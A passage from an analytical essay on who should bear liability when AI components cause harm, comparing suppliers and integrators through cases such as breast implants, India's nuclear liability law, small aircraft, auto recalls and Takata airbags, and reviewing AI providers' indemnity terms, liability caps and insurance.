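Galasso and Luo are cautious about this evidence because they don't know how many patients used each device. A device that sells badly will have few reported injuries even if it is dangerous, and doctors may have stopped using some devices on their sickest patients. The patent evidence doesn't require sales data, but it depends on a search for words such as "safe" and "failure". The finding is fairly believable because the two kinds of evidence agree and have different weaknesses.

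The two studies are compatible. A company whose main business is a device has to improve it or give up that business, while DuPont could stop supplying implant makers with little effect on its business. Together, the studies suggest that a supplier's response to liability may depend on how much it would lose by leaving the market. An AI company that sells only a diagnostic model for hospitals would lose its main business, as a device maker would. A cloud company with a few hospital customers is closer to DuPont because it would lose little.

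### When research becomes evidence

Another argument for limiting liability is that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Garcia, for example, used Google's internal research against the company. Ramakrishnan finds this effect disturbing because society relies heavily on developers themselves to discover such risks.

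Suppose victims would win one case in five without a provider's internal documents, and four in five if those documents showed that the provider knew about the fault. Investigating the fault would then quadruple what the provider expects to pay for any harm it fails to prevent. Even a free investigation would save the provider money only if it led to a fix that prevented more than three quarters of the harm, although a fix that prevented half would benefit society.

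There is some evidence from medical devices that public information about faults attracts lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device report some malfunctions and injuries in summary form, and it kept those reports in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that litigation was more likely when more reports were public, but that reports in the unpublished database had no such effect. A company that tells the public about a fault therefore has some reason to expect lawsuits, though the study does not show that companies hid serious incidents for this reason.

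Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability and does not conclude that the law should shield them. He would also extend negligence. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, he would let the victim's case reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. To address the problem of disclosure, he proposes regulation in advance, in which officials or neutral outside experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models.

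A legislature could also adopt a narrower remedy and keep reports about AI incidents out of civil trials, as American law generally does with mandatory reports about medical devices. Lawyers could still use published reports to find clients, but a developer would have less to fear from writing an honest report, and victims could still sue it for the harm.

### Whether lawsuits are worth their cost

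In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue more broadly that for many products, the costs of product liability may exceed its benefits. Firms already lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators already set safety standards, so the safety benefit of liability is only what it adds beyond that. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable safety gain from liability, yet for each dollar that victims received, the two sides spent more than a dollar on legal expenses.

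In the robot example, liability can prevent accidents and still cost more than it saves. Suppose victims who can sue recover their full losses, each dollar of compensation costs another dollar in legal expenses, and the supplier does the $40 of testing only if it is liable.

| Who is liable | Testing | Harm | Legal expenses | Total per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
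| The supplier | $40 | $100 | $100 | $240 |
| The robot maker, which cannot see the testing | $0 | $200 | $200 | $400 |

On these assumptions, society does better with no liability than with liability on the supplier. Liability on the robot maker alone is the worst of the three, because it leads to as many accidents as no liability and adds the cost of suing over them. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is therefore a reason to doubt product liability in general. It supports shielding the supplier while the integrator still pays only if adding the supplier to a lawsuit makes it far more expensive.

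Polinsky and Shavell think their argument is strongest for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because faults in these products quickly attract the attention of customers and regulators. It is weaker for products that sell in small numbers, and for harm to strangers, who cannot punish a firm by taking their business elsewhere. Foundation models are widely sold and their failures make news, but regulation is less of a substitute for liability, at least in the United States, whose pre-release rules for models Ramakrishnan calls "anemic". The argument is also weaker when a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who is a stranger to both the robot maker and its supplier.

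### Nuclear reactors and India's exception

Most countries with nuclear power go further than the implant act. Under the international Paris and Vienna conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant, rather than the companies that built the reactor or supplied its equipment, bears nearly all liability for an accident, up to a cap. Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same disaster.

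India departed from this arrangement in 2010. Section 17 of its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act let an operator that had paid compensation recover money from a supplier whose "patent or latent defects or sub-standard services" had caused the accident, as quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Appendix C*. The operator did not need a contractual right to do so. Frontline's *Provisions of the Act* (2015) lists section 46 as another worry for suppliers, because it kept other laws in force alongside the act and so could allow other claims.

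Foreign suppliers largely stayed away. *Back in Play*, from the think tank CSIS, says they considered the risk commercially unviable, even though a 2008 agreement between India and the United States had opened the way to nuclear trade. In 2015 the Obama administration tried to solve the problem with an insurance pool, but companies disliked the cost of the insurance and still feared liability. *SHANTI Act*, from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, also calls the suppliers' exposure to liability a key reason for their reluctance.

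Liability was not the only obstacle in India. The country allowed only government-owned companies to own and operate nuclear plants, and *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* (World Nuclear News) lists that restriction as the first barrier and the recourse rule as the second. Nuclear power is also expensive in India compared with solar power and storage. India's experience therefore shows that suppliers objected to liability and acted on that objection, but it doesn't show how many reactors they would have built without that liability.

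In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act. An operator can no longer recover from a supplier just because the equipment was defective. The operator generally needs a written contract granting that right, although LiveLaw's *Shared Liability* notes an exception for wilful misconduct. The act caps the operator's own liability at about $12 million to $360 million, depending on the plant's size.

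Under the new rule, a supplier's incentive to improve safety depends on what the operator bargains for, and the operator may not bargain very hard. If an accident at a large plant did $10 billion of damage, the operator would owe at most $360 million, less than 4% of the total. It would therefore pay for only a small part of the safety its suppliers could provide, unless the risk of losing its plant or a demand from the regulator led it to pay for more. CSIS welcomes the removal of supplier liability but warns that the caps may be too low for a catastrophe, and recommends a government fund to cover the rest. LiveLaw argues that recourse had been a critical incentive for suppliers to make safe equipment. That is plausible, but there was little opportunity to test it because the earlier law kept many foreign suppliers out of the country.

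It is too early to tell whether suppliers will return. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences because it was still writing the rules, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). The New Indian Express reported in *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026) that American companies were preparing comments on a draft in August. The Indian power company NTPC was still asking for changes in September, according to Business Standard's *NTPC suggests four amendments to draft SHANTI rules for nuclear power* (2026).

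### Old aircraft and more careful pilots

Small aircraft provide evidence on accidents themselves. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old. Cessna then resumed making piston-engined aircraft.

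The act protects makers of parts as well as makers of whole aircraft. A replacement part starts a new 18-year period of its own, so the maker of a two-year-old fuel pump is still liable for it even if the aircraft is forty years old. The act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. It does not protect a manufacturer from claims by people injured on the ground, and it does not protect a manufacturer that concealed relevant safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration. The exception for concealment partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern, because a manufacturer that hides a fault can lose its protection.

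In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to find that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was no longer liable. They argue that owners and pilots take more care when they can no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, and their evidence on how owners and pilots behaved supports this.

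This supports the view that shielding manufacturers need not make people less safe, but it concerns aircraft that already exist. When an aircraft reaches the 18-year limit, its manufacturer can still issue warnings and sell better parts, but it made its most important safety decisions when it designed the aircraft. Helland and Tabarrok's comparison cannot show whether manufacturers design new aircraft less carefully because their liability will eventually end. Any such effect is probably modest, since the manufacturer of a new aircraft still faces 18 years of possible lawsuits, and at an interest rate of 5%, a dollar of damages 18 years from now costs only 42 cents today.

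The result resembles De Chiara and colleagues' finding that a doctor may stop checking an AI system's answers if the supplier pays for mistakes. A liability shield works best when the people who bear the loss can prevent it. A pilot can inspect the aircraft and cancel a flight in bad weather. A hospital can check an AI system's diagnosis, but it cannot inspect how the model was trained.

### Which AI suppliers are like a polymer maker

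Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw, as the polymer makers did. In these fields, large companies supply general-purpose inputs, many of their customers are start-ups that could go bankrupt, and harm is hard to predict. But AI suppliers differ in how much they know about the final product and how much they can do to make it safer.

Among AI suppliers, the closest match to a polymer maker is a company that sells chips or standard cloud services. It has thousands of customers in unrelated businesses and cannot stop a customer's chatbot from inventing a refund rule. If it had to defend a lawsuit every time a customer's product failed, it might refuse to serve small medical companies, and no model would be better tested. The *Garcia* ruling is more worrying for these suppliers than for most because it counted chips and cloud services among the signs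 that Google took part in the app.

Some data vendors resemble DuPont and others resemble Vitek. A vendor that sells a huge general collection of text knows little about how it will be used. One that labels scans for a cancer detector knows exactly what the buyer will do with them, and careless labelling could lead to deaths. A volunteer who maintains a free software library is even less able than DuPont to pay for a defence, and might stop maintaining it. A company that sells a tool for issuing refunds, or fine-tunes a model for an airline, is more like Vitek because it has chosen its market and designed its product for it.

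Like a polymer maker, a foundation model provider has a wide range of customers and substantial assets, but it can do far more about safety, especially if it runs the model itself. A provider that releases its model for anyone to download looks more like a polymer maker after the release, but before it, the provider made the same decisions about training and testing as one that runs its own model.

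A provider that runs its own model also has options other than serving everyone or leaving an industry. In the Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball suggests that AI companies could agree different terms with each customer, such as a more generous indemnity for a florist than for a hospital. Polymer makers found it hard to treat customers differently because their materials passed through wholesalers, whereas a model provider that sells through an API at least knows who its customers are.

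Ball would shield developers from lawsuits if they accept such contracts. He also considers protecting developers that submit to a regulator like the FDA, or those that follow industry standards. The RISE Act would similarly protect developers that publish details of their models. How each bargain affects safety depends on whether developers must do the work that lawsuits would otherwise have encouraged. A disclosure rule is easy to satisfy and might change little, while a regulator that tests models could detect work that customers don't see.

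Applying the implant act's conditions to AI models would be risky. A polymer maker gives up little useful safety work by staying out of implant design, but a model provider that avoided involvement in its customers' products to keep its protection might stop helping a hospital test the model on real patients' records, where many of the faults would appear.

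## Whether contracts carry the loss back to AI suppliers

An integrator that has paid for an accident can recover money from a supplier only if the law gives it a claim and the contract leaves that claim intact. If contracts block recovery, the supplier bears the loss only through prices or lost orders, which weakens the argument that integrator liability is enough. Under their published standard terms, the large model providers pay for many copyright claims against their customers and for very little else.

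### Which claims the provider pays

Suppose the airline builds its assistant on a model from Anthropic, under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. If a publisher sues the airline because the assistant's output copied a protected text, Anthropic will take over the defence and pay any judgment. But the airline must defend itself and bear any loss if a passenger complains that the assistant invented a refund rule. Anthropic supplies output "as is", without promising accuracy, and leaves the airline to judge whether the output suits its purpose. The airline must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

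OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise indemnify customers' use of output only against intellectual property claims. A company that lets one of OpenAI's agents make purchases is responsible for whatever the agent buys. Google also indemnifies its cloud customers against intellectual property claims, according to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. None of these indemnities covers claims from people the product injures, job applicants it unlawfully rejects or travellers it misinforms.

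Even the copyright promises have gaps, and one particularly affects integrators. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service with technology or content from elsewhere, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion. Integrators combine components, so a provider could dispute a claim if the copied text came from the airline's search tool. Google Cloud gives no indemnity for pre-release products and generally limits its liability for them to at most $25,000.

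A cloud company that sells another firm's model may not cover the buyer's losses from it. Google Cloud sells other companies' models, but the only foundation models on its list of indemnified services are Google's own. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, lets customers connect outside models. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft does not cover copyright claims over those models' output unless the model runs on its Azure OpenAI service with the required safeguards.

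### When the integrator has to protect the supplier

Some contracts instead move the loss from the AI supplier to the integrator. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, since replaced, required customers to indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to the applications they built. If a robot maker had signed that agreement and an injured person had sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could have asked the robot maker to reimburse the damages and lawyers' fees, with no cap. A law that lets victims sue model providers may therefore change little about who finally pays.

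Such an indemnity clause might not fully protect a careless provider, because American courts often refuse to apply a general indemnity to the protected firm's own negligence unless the wording clearly covers it. But the agreement kept disputes out of court, so the robot maker would have to win that argument in arbitration.

Anthropic's version is narrower. The customer covers claims related to the data it or its users submit, and claims about use that breaks Anthropic's rules. The data clause could still be read broadly, because every chatbot answer responds to something a user or the integrator submitted. Google's customers cover claims about their data and applications, and in October 2026 Google extended the clause to breaches involving AI agents, as ConductAtlas records.

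Free components usually come with no protection for the integrator. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, whose trained weights users can download, disclaims liability and requires users to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim arising from their use of the models. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many other open-weight models carry, also disclaims nearly all liability. It lets an integrator offer customers a warranty, but the integrator must then indemnify the software's contributors against any liability that the warranty causes them.

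Commercial data vendors mostly negotiate their contracts privately. Public datasets often carry a Creative Commons licence, under which the publisher offers the data as is and accepts no liability as far as the law allows. Tool makers' terms vary. The automation company IPsoft does not cover claims that its AI output infringes intellectual property, whereas the big model providers would partly cover them. IPsoft also says that it does not test the output. OpenAI tells customers that it has not verified connectors to other companies' applications and that customers use these connectors at their own risk.

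| Terms and date | Third-party claims the supplier covers | Limit on the supplier's other liability | Third-party claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Intellectual property | 12 months' fees | Its inputs and data; use against the rules |
| OpenAI, May 2025 (since replaced) | Intellectual property | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Its applications and content; use in breach of the agreement |
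| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Intellectual property | 12 months' fees; at most $25,000 for pre-release products | Its data and applications; use against the rules, including by AI agents |
| Llama 4 licence, April 2025 | None | No liability | Any claim from its use or distribution of the model |
| Apache 2.0 licence, 2004 | None | No liability, with narrow exceptions | Claims caused by warranties it offers to others |
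| Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, 2013 | None | No liability, so far as the law allows | None |

OpenAI's newer agreement, effective from January 2026, keeps the 12-month limit and the intellectual property indemnity, according to ConductAtlas.

In March 2025, TermScout, a company that sells contract reviews and certification, worked with CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology, to estimate how common these terms are. According to State of AI, they found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, and 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. The largest providers' copyright promises are therefore better than what most vendors offer. TermScout has a commercial interest in showing buyers that contracts need review. State of AI also lists a cap for Anthropic that differs from the one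 in Anthropic's commercial terms, so its summary deserves some caution. The percentages count vendors rather than sales, so a small start-up has as much weight as OpenAI.

### What a cap does to the supplier's incentive

In the robot example, spending $40 per robot on testing saves the supplier $100 per robot if it has to pay the full $1 million for each accident. If a contract limits its payment to $100,000 per accident, testing saves it only $10 per robot, so it does not test. The limit would have to be at least $400,000 for the testing to pay for itself.

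Real caps are usually stricter, because they limit what a supplier pays in total rather than per accident. Suppose the robot maker sells 10,000 robots a year and pays the supplier $50 for each, or $500,000 in all, and the contract caps the supplier's total payments for accidents at one year's fees. Without testing, the robots cause two accidents a year on average, and the first one uses up the $500,000. The supplier therefore cares only about whether there is at least one accident.

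If accidents happen independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−a)

where a is the average number per year. That is about 86% without testing and 63% with it. Testing reduces the supplier's expected payment by 23% of $500,000, or about $116,000, but costs $400,000. The supplier would test only if the cap were about $1.5 million, or three years' fees. Because the robots share one vision model, accidents may well come in clusters, and a single cap would then cover an even smaller part of the loss.

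This calculation overstates how much of the loss the existing terms carry back to the supplier, since it assumes that the supplier owes something for every accident. Under the standard terms, the robot maker would first have to establish a claim against a supplier that promised almost nothing about accuracy or safety. Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as to breach of contract, so it would probably also limit a claim for contribution. Exceptions such as the one for gross negligence in OpenAI's 2025 agreement give a supplier a reason to avoid extreme carelessness, but skipping one more round of worthwhile testing would rarely be that careless.

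### How carmakers recover the cost of bad parts

Car manufacturers regularly recover much more than a year's fees from their suppliers. In 2021 General Motors recalled all of its Chevrolet Bolt electric cars because their batteries could catch fire. The recall was expected to cost about $2 billion, and LG, whose companies made the batteries, agreed to cover about $1.9 billion of that.

For smaller faults, a carmaker and its supplier often examine a sample of the parts that dealers send back. If the supplier caused 60% of the failures in the sample, it pays 60% of the warranty costs for that part. The firms don't have to argue about each car, and the supplier pays more when it makes more bad parts.

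Making each firm pay for the accidents it causes can lead both to take precautions when no fixed split of the loss would. Suppose testing the vision model costs the supplier $60 and reduces accident losses by $100, while supervising installation costs the robot maker $30 and reduces them by $60. If investigators can tell whether the model or the installation caused an accident, both firms act because each saves more than it spends. If the robot maker pays whenever the cause remains unknown, the supplier still tests as long as investigators trace at least 60% of the accidents its model causes.

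In 2009, the operations researchers Gary Chao, Seyed Iravani and Canan Savaskan studied recall costs using a mathematical model in which a manufacturer and its supplier cannot observe each other's work on quality. They found that sharing the costs according to the cause of failure could lead both firms to make the right effort. Investigating failures selectively was more profitable than investigating every failure. When the supplier in the model knew more than the manufacturer about the quality of its part, offering the supplier a choice of contracts reduced the manufacturer's costs and improved the product.

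This work shows that sharing recall costs can improve quality, but there is much less evidence on how far it does in practice. Carmakers that share costs also inspect factories, approve parts before production and threaten to buy elsewhere, so the contract's effect is hard to isolate.

Recovery also depends on agreement about the cause. In 2001 Ford replaced about 13 million Firestone tyres, at an estimated cost of $3 billion, while Firestone insisted that the tyres were safe and blamed Ford's vehicle. Four years later Firestone's parent company, Bridgestone, paid Ford $240 million to settle the recall claims. AI firms are more likely to have disputes like this one than to agree on the cause, as GM and LG did. An engineer can cut open a failed battery, but the source of a model's wrong answer is harder to trace, and the provider may have replaced the model before anyone investigates.

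Carmakers also have more bargaining power over their suppliers than most AI integrators do. A carmaker buys parts made to its own specification and may account for much of a supplier's revenue. Most companies that buy access to a foundation model are small customers of a very large supplier, and they accept its published terms without negotiating.

### Whether buyers could get better terms

Copyright indemnities are the best evidence that providers will accept risk when buyers insist. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment* (2023) reports that Microsoft extended its indemnity to its Copilot products in September 2023 after customers raised concerns. By the end of that year, OpenAI, Google, IBM, Adobe and Anthropic were also offering protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.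 Competition spread these indemnities through the market within months, without any change in the law. OpenAI and Anthropic also exempt them from their liability caps.

Copyright was an unusually easy risk for providers to accept, however, because they chose the training data themselves and copyright owners were already suing them over it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. A provider that has to defend its training methods anyway can protect its customers at little extra cost, since a victory helps in every case. Claims about injuries and bad advice depend much more on what each customer does with the model, so winning one does little to help the provider defend against the next.

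Providers already protect themselves against careless customers when they offer copyright indemnities. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer that builds its own product on Azure OpenAI is covered only if it instructs the model not to infringe copyright and tests its product for copied material. For many uses, it must also switch on certain filters. It must keep its test results and show them to Microsoft if it makes a claim. A provider could offer a hospital an indemnity for wrong diagnoses on similar conditions, such as a doctor's review of every answer. De Chiara and colleagues' rule, which makes the supplier liable only if the integrator checks, would work similarly. Standard terms therefore probably lack such indemnities more because the risk is large and most buyers have little bargaining power than because the clause is hard to write.

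Large customers can negotiate contracts that may differ considerably from the published ones. For example, in Google's terms for American government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, the customer's promise to protect Google does not apply if the law forbids the customer to make it. This relieves the buyer of a burden but does not make Google pay for any more of the harm.

If some large customers have obtained full indemnities for injuries, small customers could also benefit. Testing a shared model costs the provider $40 for every robot that uses it, but the provider gets the $100 saving only on robots whose makers hold an indemnity. It would therefore test the model once those makers accounted for 40% of the robots. Small customers would not benefit if the provider protected the large ones with separate filters and left the shared model unchanged.

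The prospect of losing sales can also make up for a low liability cap. A supplier that pays $100,000 after an accident will still do the $40 of testing if each accident also costs it $300,000 in future profits. For a leading provider, $300,000 is a small sum, and a widely reported death could cost it far more. But the supplier loses sales only when customers connect the accident with its component. A passenger who gets a bad answer from an airline's assistant blames the airline, and the airline may not know whether another model would have done better.

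When every provider refuses to cover injuries, the robot maker cannot use the refusals to tell which model is safest. Geistfeld's point that buyers can learn from a seller's refusal to give a warranty is therefore not much help here either.

### Insurance as another route

An insurer that covers the robot maker has the same interest in safe components as the robot maker did. Suppose it covers accidents in full and charges its expected payout of $200 per robot. If it lowers the premium to $100 for robots with a tested vision model, the robot maker will pay up to $100 more for that model, and the supplier will test. The contract between the robot maker and the supplier doesn't have to change. But this works only if the insurer can verify the testing and the policy limit is high. If the policy pays at most $300,000 per accident, testing saves the insurer only $30.

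An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation), but it gets no better right than the customer had. If the robot maker has agreed to cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the cap also limits what the insurer can recover. An insurer might charge more to a company that has signed away its claims, which would at least make the cost of the cap visible.

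During 2025 several insurers moved to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims involving almost any use of AI, for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. In November the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply its own yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that create content), which insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These would exclude claims over a chatbot that tells a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products, but probably not claims over a robot's vision model that only recognises objects.

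Insurance exclusions affect large and small integrators differently. A wealthy company that loses its cover has to pay for accidents itself, so it takes more interest in how its suppliers work. For a company with few assets, losing cover makes the insolvency problem worse. Many integrators are small, so widespread exclusions would probably weaken the pressure on suppliers overall.

Specialist insurers have started to sell the AI coverage that general insurers exclude, and some assess the technology before insuring it. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has backed performance guarantees that AI suppliers give their customers. The supplier promises a level of accuracy, Munich Re assesses the model, and the customer receives compensation if the model falls short. This arrangement resembles the contract that pays by results, with an expert checking the supplier's work for buyers who can't check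 it themselves. Munich Re's backing also lets a small supplier offer a guarantee it couldn't afford to honor alone.

Other policies affect the supplier less directly. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla first assesses the model, and the policy pays if the model later performs worse than it did in that assessment. If an assistant gave 5% wrong answers in the assessment and still gives 5%, the policy would not pay, even if one of those answers caused a large loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. Its customers are mostly companies that build and sell agents, so its auditors see more of the finished agent than of how another company trained the underlying model.

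### The contract data that would settle the question

The published terms are strong evidence about small integrators but weak evidence about large ones. To measure how much of the loss returns to suppliers, researchers would need the signed contracts of large customers whose use of AI can cause serious harm, such as hospitals, carmakers and banks. The most useful figure would be the maximum a supplier could owe after an accident, as a share of what the integrator could owe. Public hospitals and government agencies often have to release their contracts on request, so researchers could start with those.

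Researchers would also need records of what happens after a loss, because firms sometimes pay more than a contract requires to avoid losing a customer, and sometimes settle for less. Insurers and arbitrators hold most of these records and rarely publish them. If a provider sold the same model with and without an indemnity for injuries, the difference in price would also help by showing what the provider expects to pay for accidents. It would be even more useful if a provider introduced such an indemnity for one industry, because researchers could compare its testing and its models' failures in that industry before and after the change.

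## Whether a buyer can detect a supplier's shortcuts: airbag inflators and AI models

If contracts pass little of the loss back to suppliers, an integrator has to protect itself by buying safe components, so it must be able to tell which ones are safe. Even carmakers, which employ thousands of engineers, write detailed specifications and approve parts before production, can fail at this. In the United States, 19 vehicle manufacturers sold cars with airbags from the Japanese company Takata, some of which exploded and killed people in minor crashes.

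### A propellant that decayed with age

An airbag inflator is a metal canister in which a propellant burns within a fraction of a second, releasing gas that fills the bag. In the late 1990s Takata began developing inflators that burned ammonium nitrate, a cheap compound best known as a fertiliser and an explosive. Moisture and temperature changes can break it down, so Takata used a variant meant to be more stable.

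Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), the result of a 13-month investigation for a coalition of carmakers, attributes the explosions to three conditions that all had to be present: the inflator contained no drying agent, its seals let in humid air, and the car went through years of repeated heating and cooling. Together they degraded the propellant, which then burned too fast and raised the pressure until the canister burst and threw metal at the people in the car.

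The *Fact Sheet* (2016) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates that this decay takes six to nine years in hot and humid states and 15 to 20 in the states with the least heat and humidity. The propellant decays even in an inflator with no manufacturing defect. A carmaker could therefore test a thousand new inflators, find nothing wrong, and still sell cars that would become dangerous within a decade.

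The car in which an inflator was installed also mattered. Orbital ATK lists test results for one type of inflator from cars that had been on the road. Of 6,452 inflators from one car model, 188 failed, but none of the 9,264 from another model did. Some cars get hotter inside than others, though differences in the inflators' ages may explain part of the gap. A company that sold only the second model could have tested thousands of old inflators from its own cars and concluded that the design was safe.

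### A few dollars per airbag

*The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (2016), a *New York Times* investigation republished by the Anchorage Daily News, describes why carmakers bought these inflators. In the late 1990s, General Motors told its supplier Autoliv to match the price of Takata's airbag or risk losing the business, according to Linda Rink, then a scientist at Autoliv. Her team heard that Takata's inflators were up to 30% cheaper per module, a saving of several dollars. Autoliv's chemists took Takata airbags apart, identified the propellant and refused to use it. When they fired a mock-up, it destroyed the test fixture.

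So a competitor could find the danger by taking the product apart. Another airbag maker, TRW, did use ammonium nitrate for a few years, but it freeze-dried the compound, welded its inflators airtight and added a valve to release excess pressure. These safeguards were not cost-effective, and TRW gave up the compound in 2006. Carmakers that chose on price had reason to prefer Takata's version, which did not even contain a drying agent.

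The Mississippi Chemical Corporation, a fertiliser maker and one of the chemical companies that Takata approached, also had doubts. An internal memo from March 2000 records that early talks about supplying Takata with ammonium nitrate broke down over liability. The fear of lawsuits led the company to hesitate over a product that really was dangerous, although people who want to shield suppliers from liability worry about refusals like this.

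### What Takata told its customers

Takata normally had to send carmakers a report showing that an inflator met their specifications before they put it into production. Its American subsidiary ran the tests behind these reports. Takata admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, that from about 2000 to 2015 it had removed, altered or invented results. Its executives called this "XX-ing" the data, and in 2005 two of them agreed by email that they had "no choice" but to do it. Most of the false figures concerned the force with which the inflators fired and the gases they gave off. Senior executives knew about some of the falsification by 2009 but disciplined nobody until 2015.

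A former Takata engineer described another kind of cheating to the *Times*. Workers at a plant in Georgia checked for leaks by putting helium into an inflator and looking for helium outside it. If an inflator leaked, they tested it again and again until the helium ran out and the inflator passed. They then gave it a new bar code so nobody could trace the earlier failures. Honda said it learned of this only when its lawyers questioned the engineer under oath.

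It is less clear that honest reports would have saved lives. Takata agreed in its plea that carmakers would have insisted on repairs or refused the inflators. Safety Research & Strategies (2017), a consultancy that investigates vehicle defects, calls this nonsense. It quotes an independent audit carried out at Honda's request in 2015, which found many manipulated results but none that pointed to explosive ruptures. Takata, however, admitted to withholding results that did include ruptures. The audit's finding and Takata's admission may both be true, since the audit covered only four designs in Honda's cars. In any case, carmakers would have learned little about ten-year-old inflators from accurate tests of new ones.

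### What carmakers could have known

Carmakers had other warnings. In 2004 a consortium of American carmakers updated its specifications to require extra stability tests for ammonium nitrate inflators. The specifications also called for ageing tests in heat and high humidity, the conditions that later proved deadly. The *Times* concluded that nobody had enforced the specifications.

A Takata inflator ruptured in a BMW in 2003 and another in a Honda in 2004. Honda first recalled 4,000 cars in 2008, and according to Safety Research & Strategies, it knew of 11 ruptures by 2009. Other carmakers did not begin recalls until 2013. Honda had also influenced the design in 2000, when it insisted on differently shaped pieces of propellant four months before production. This left Takata little time to test a new production line.

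A Honda spokesman told the *Times* that in the late 1990s nobody in the industry understood that the propellant was risky. This is hard to accept because published studies had warned about the compound for decades and Autoliv's chemists saw the problem at once. On this evidence, carmakers probably couldn't have detected the falsified data, but they could have identified the propellant and aged some inflators in a hot, damp chamber.

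Carmakers also didn't punish Takata much by taking their orders elsewhere. In 2015, after years of recalls, Takata had 22% of the world airbag market and its best sales since 2007, though some of those sales may have been replacements for its own recalled parts.

### Who paid

Takata's inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400, as Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reported in November. At least 20 of the dead were in Hondas. Carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide. The latest recall covers inflators that do contain a drying agent, and none of them has ruptured. Honda and Toyota recalled them because tests and computer models of ageing showed early signs of decay. Carmakers can therefore find this kind of fault before it hurts anyone if they keep looking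 for it.

In February 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received a $1 billion penalty, most of which went to carmakers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. The carmakers legally counted as victims of the fraud. Takata's American businesses filed for bankruptcy that June, listing liabilities of $10–50 billion and assets of $1–10 billion, according to the law firm Milbank (2018). The bankruptcy plan set up a trust for injured people. It also protected carmakers that joined the plan from further airbag lawsuits, Carrier Management (2018) reported. Carmakers contributed money for victims, according to The Star's *Judge approves Takata's US bankruptcy plan* (2018).

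| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Takata | Carmakers' recall costs | $850 million |
| Takata | Injuries, through the criminal case | $125 million |
| Takata's bankruptcy trust | Injuries | $140 million at the start |
| Takata | Criminal fine | $25 million |
| Takata | Civil penalty from the regulator in 2015 | $70 million in cash, with $130 million more if it broke the terms |
| Eight carmakers | Settlements of class actions by consumers | More than $1.5 billion |
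| Carmakers | Recalls | Tens of billions of dollars |

Gardner Business Media's *Takata Opens $850 Million Fund to Pay Carmakers for Airbag Woes* attributes the recall figure to analysts. The settlement figure comes from *Eight Automakers Reach More Than $1.5 Billion in Settlements*, by Podhurst Orseck, a law firm that led the case for the plaintiffs. Even if the recalls cost only $20 billion, the $850 million from Takata covered about 4% of that. If the carmakers saved $4 on each of the 67 million airbags under recall in the United States, they saved about $270 million, far less than the recalls cost them.

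Injured people waited years for modest sums. Carscoops' *Takata Pays $9.8 Million in Restitution to 102 Victims* (2019) reported that the first payments from the criminal case went to 102 people and ranged from $643 to $608,013. In 2021 the funds allocated another $46 million to 161 claimants. For comparison, Carrier Management (2025) reported that a Miami jury awarded $3 million to a man after a piece of an inflator badly injured his arm.

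### Liability that came too late

Takata was itself liable for its defective parts, so the case does not show that concentrating liability on carmakers led Takata to neglect safety. Autoliv faced the same law and price pressure but rejected the propellant Takata used.

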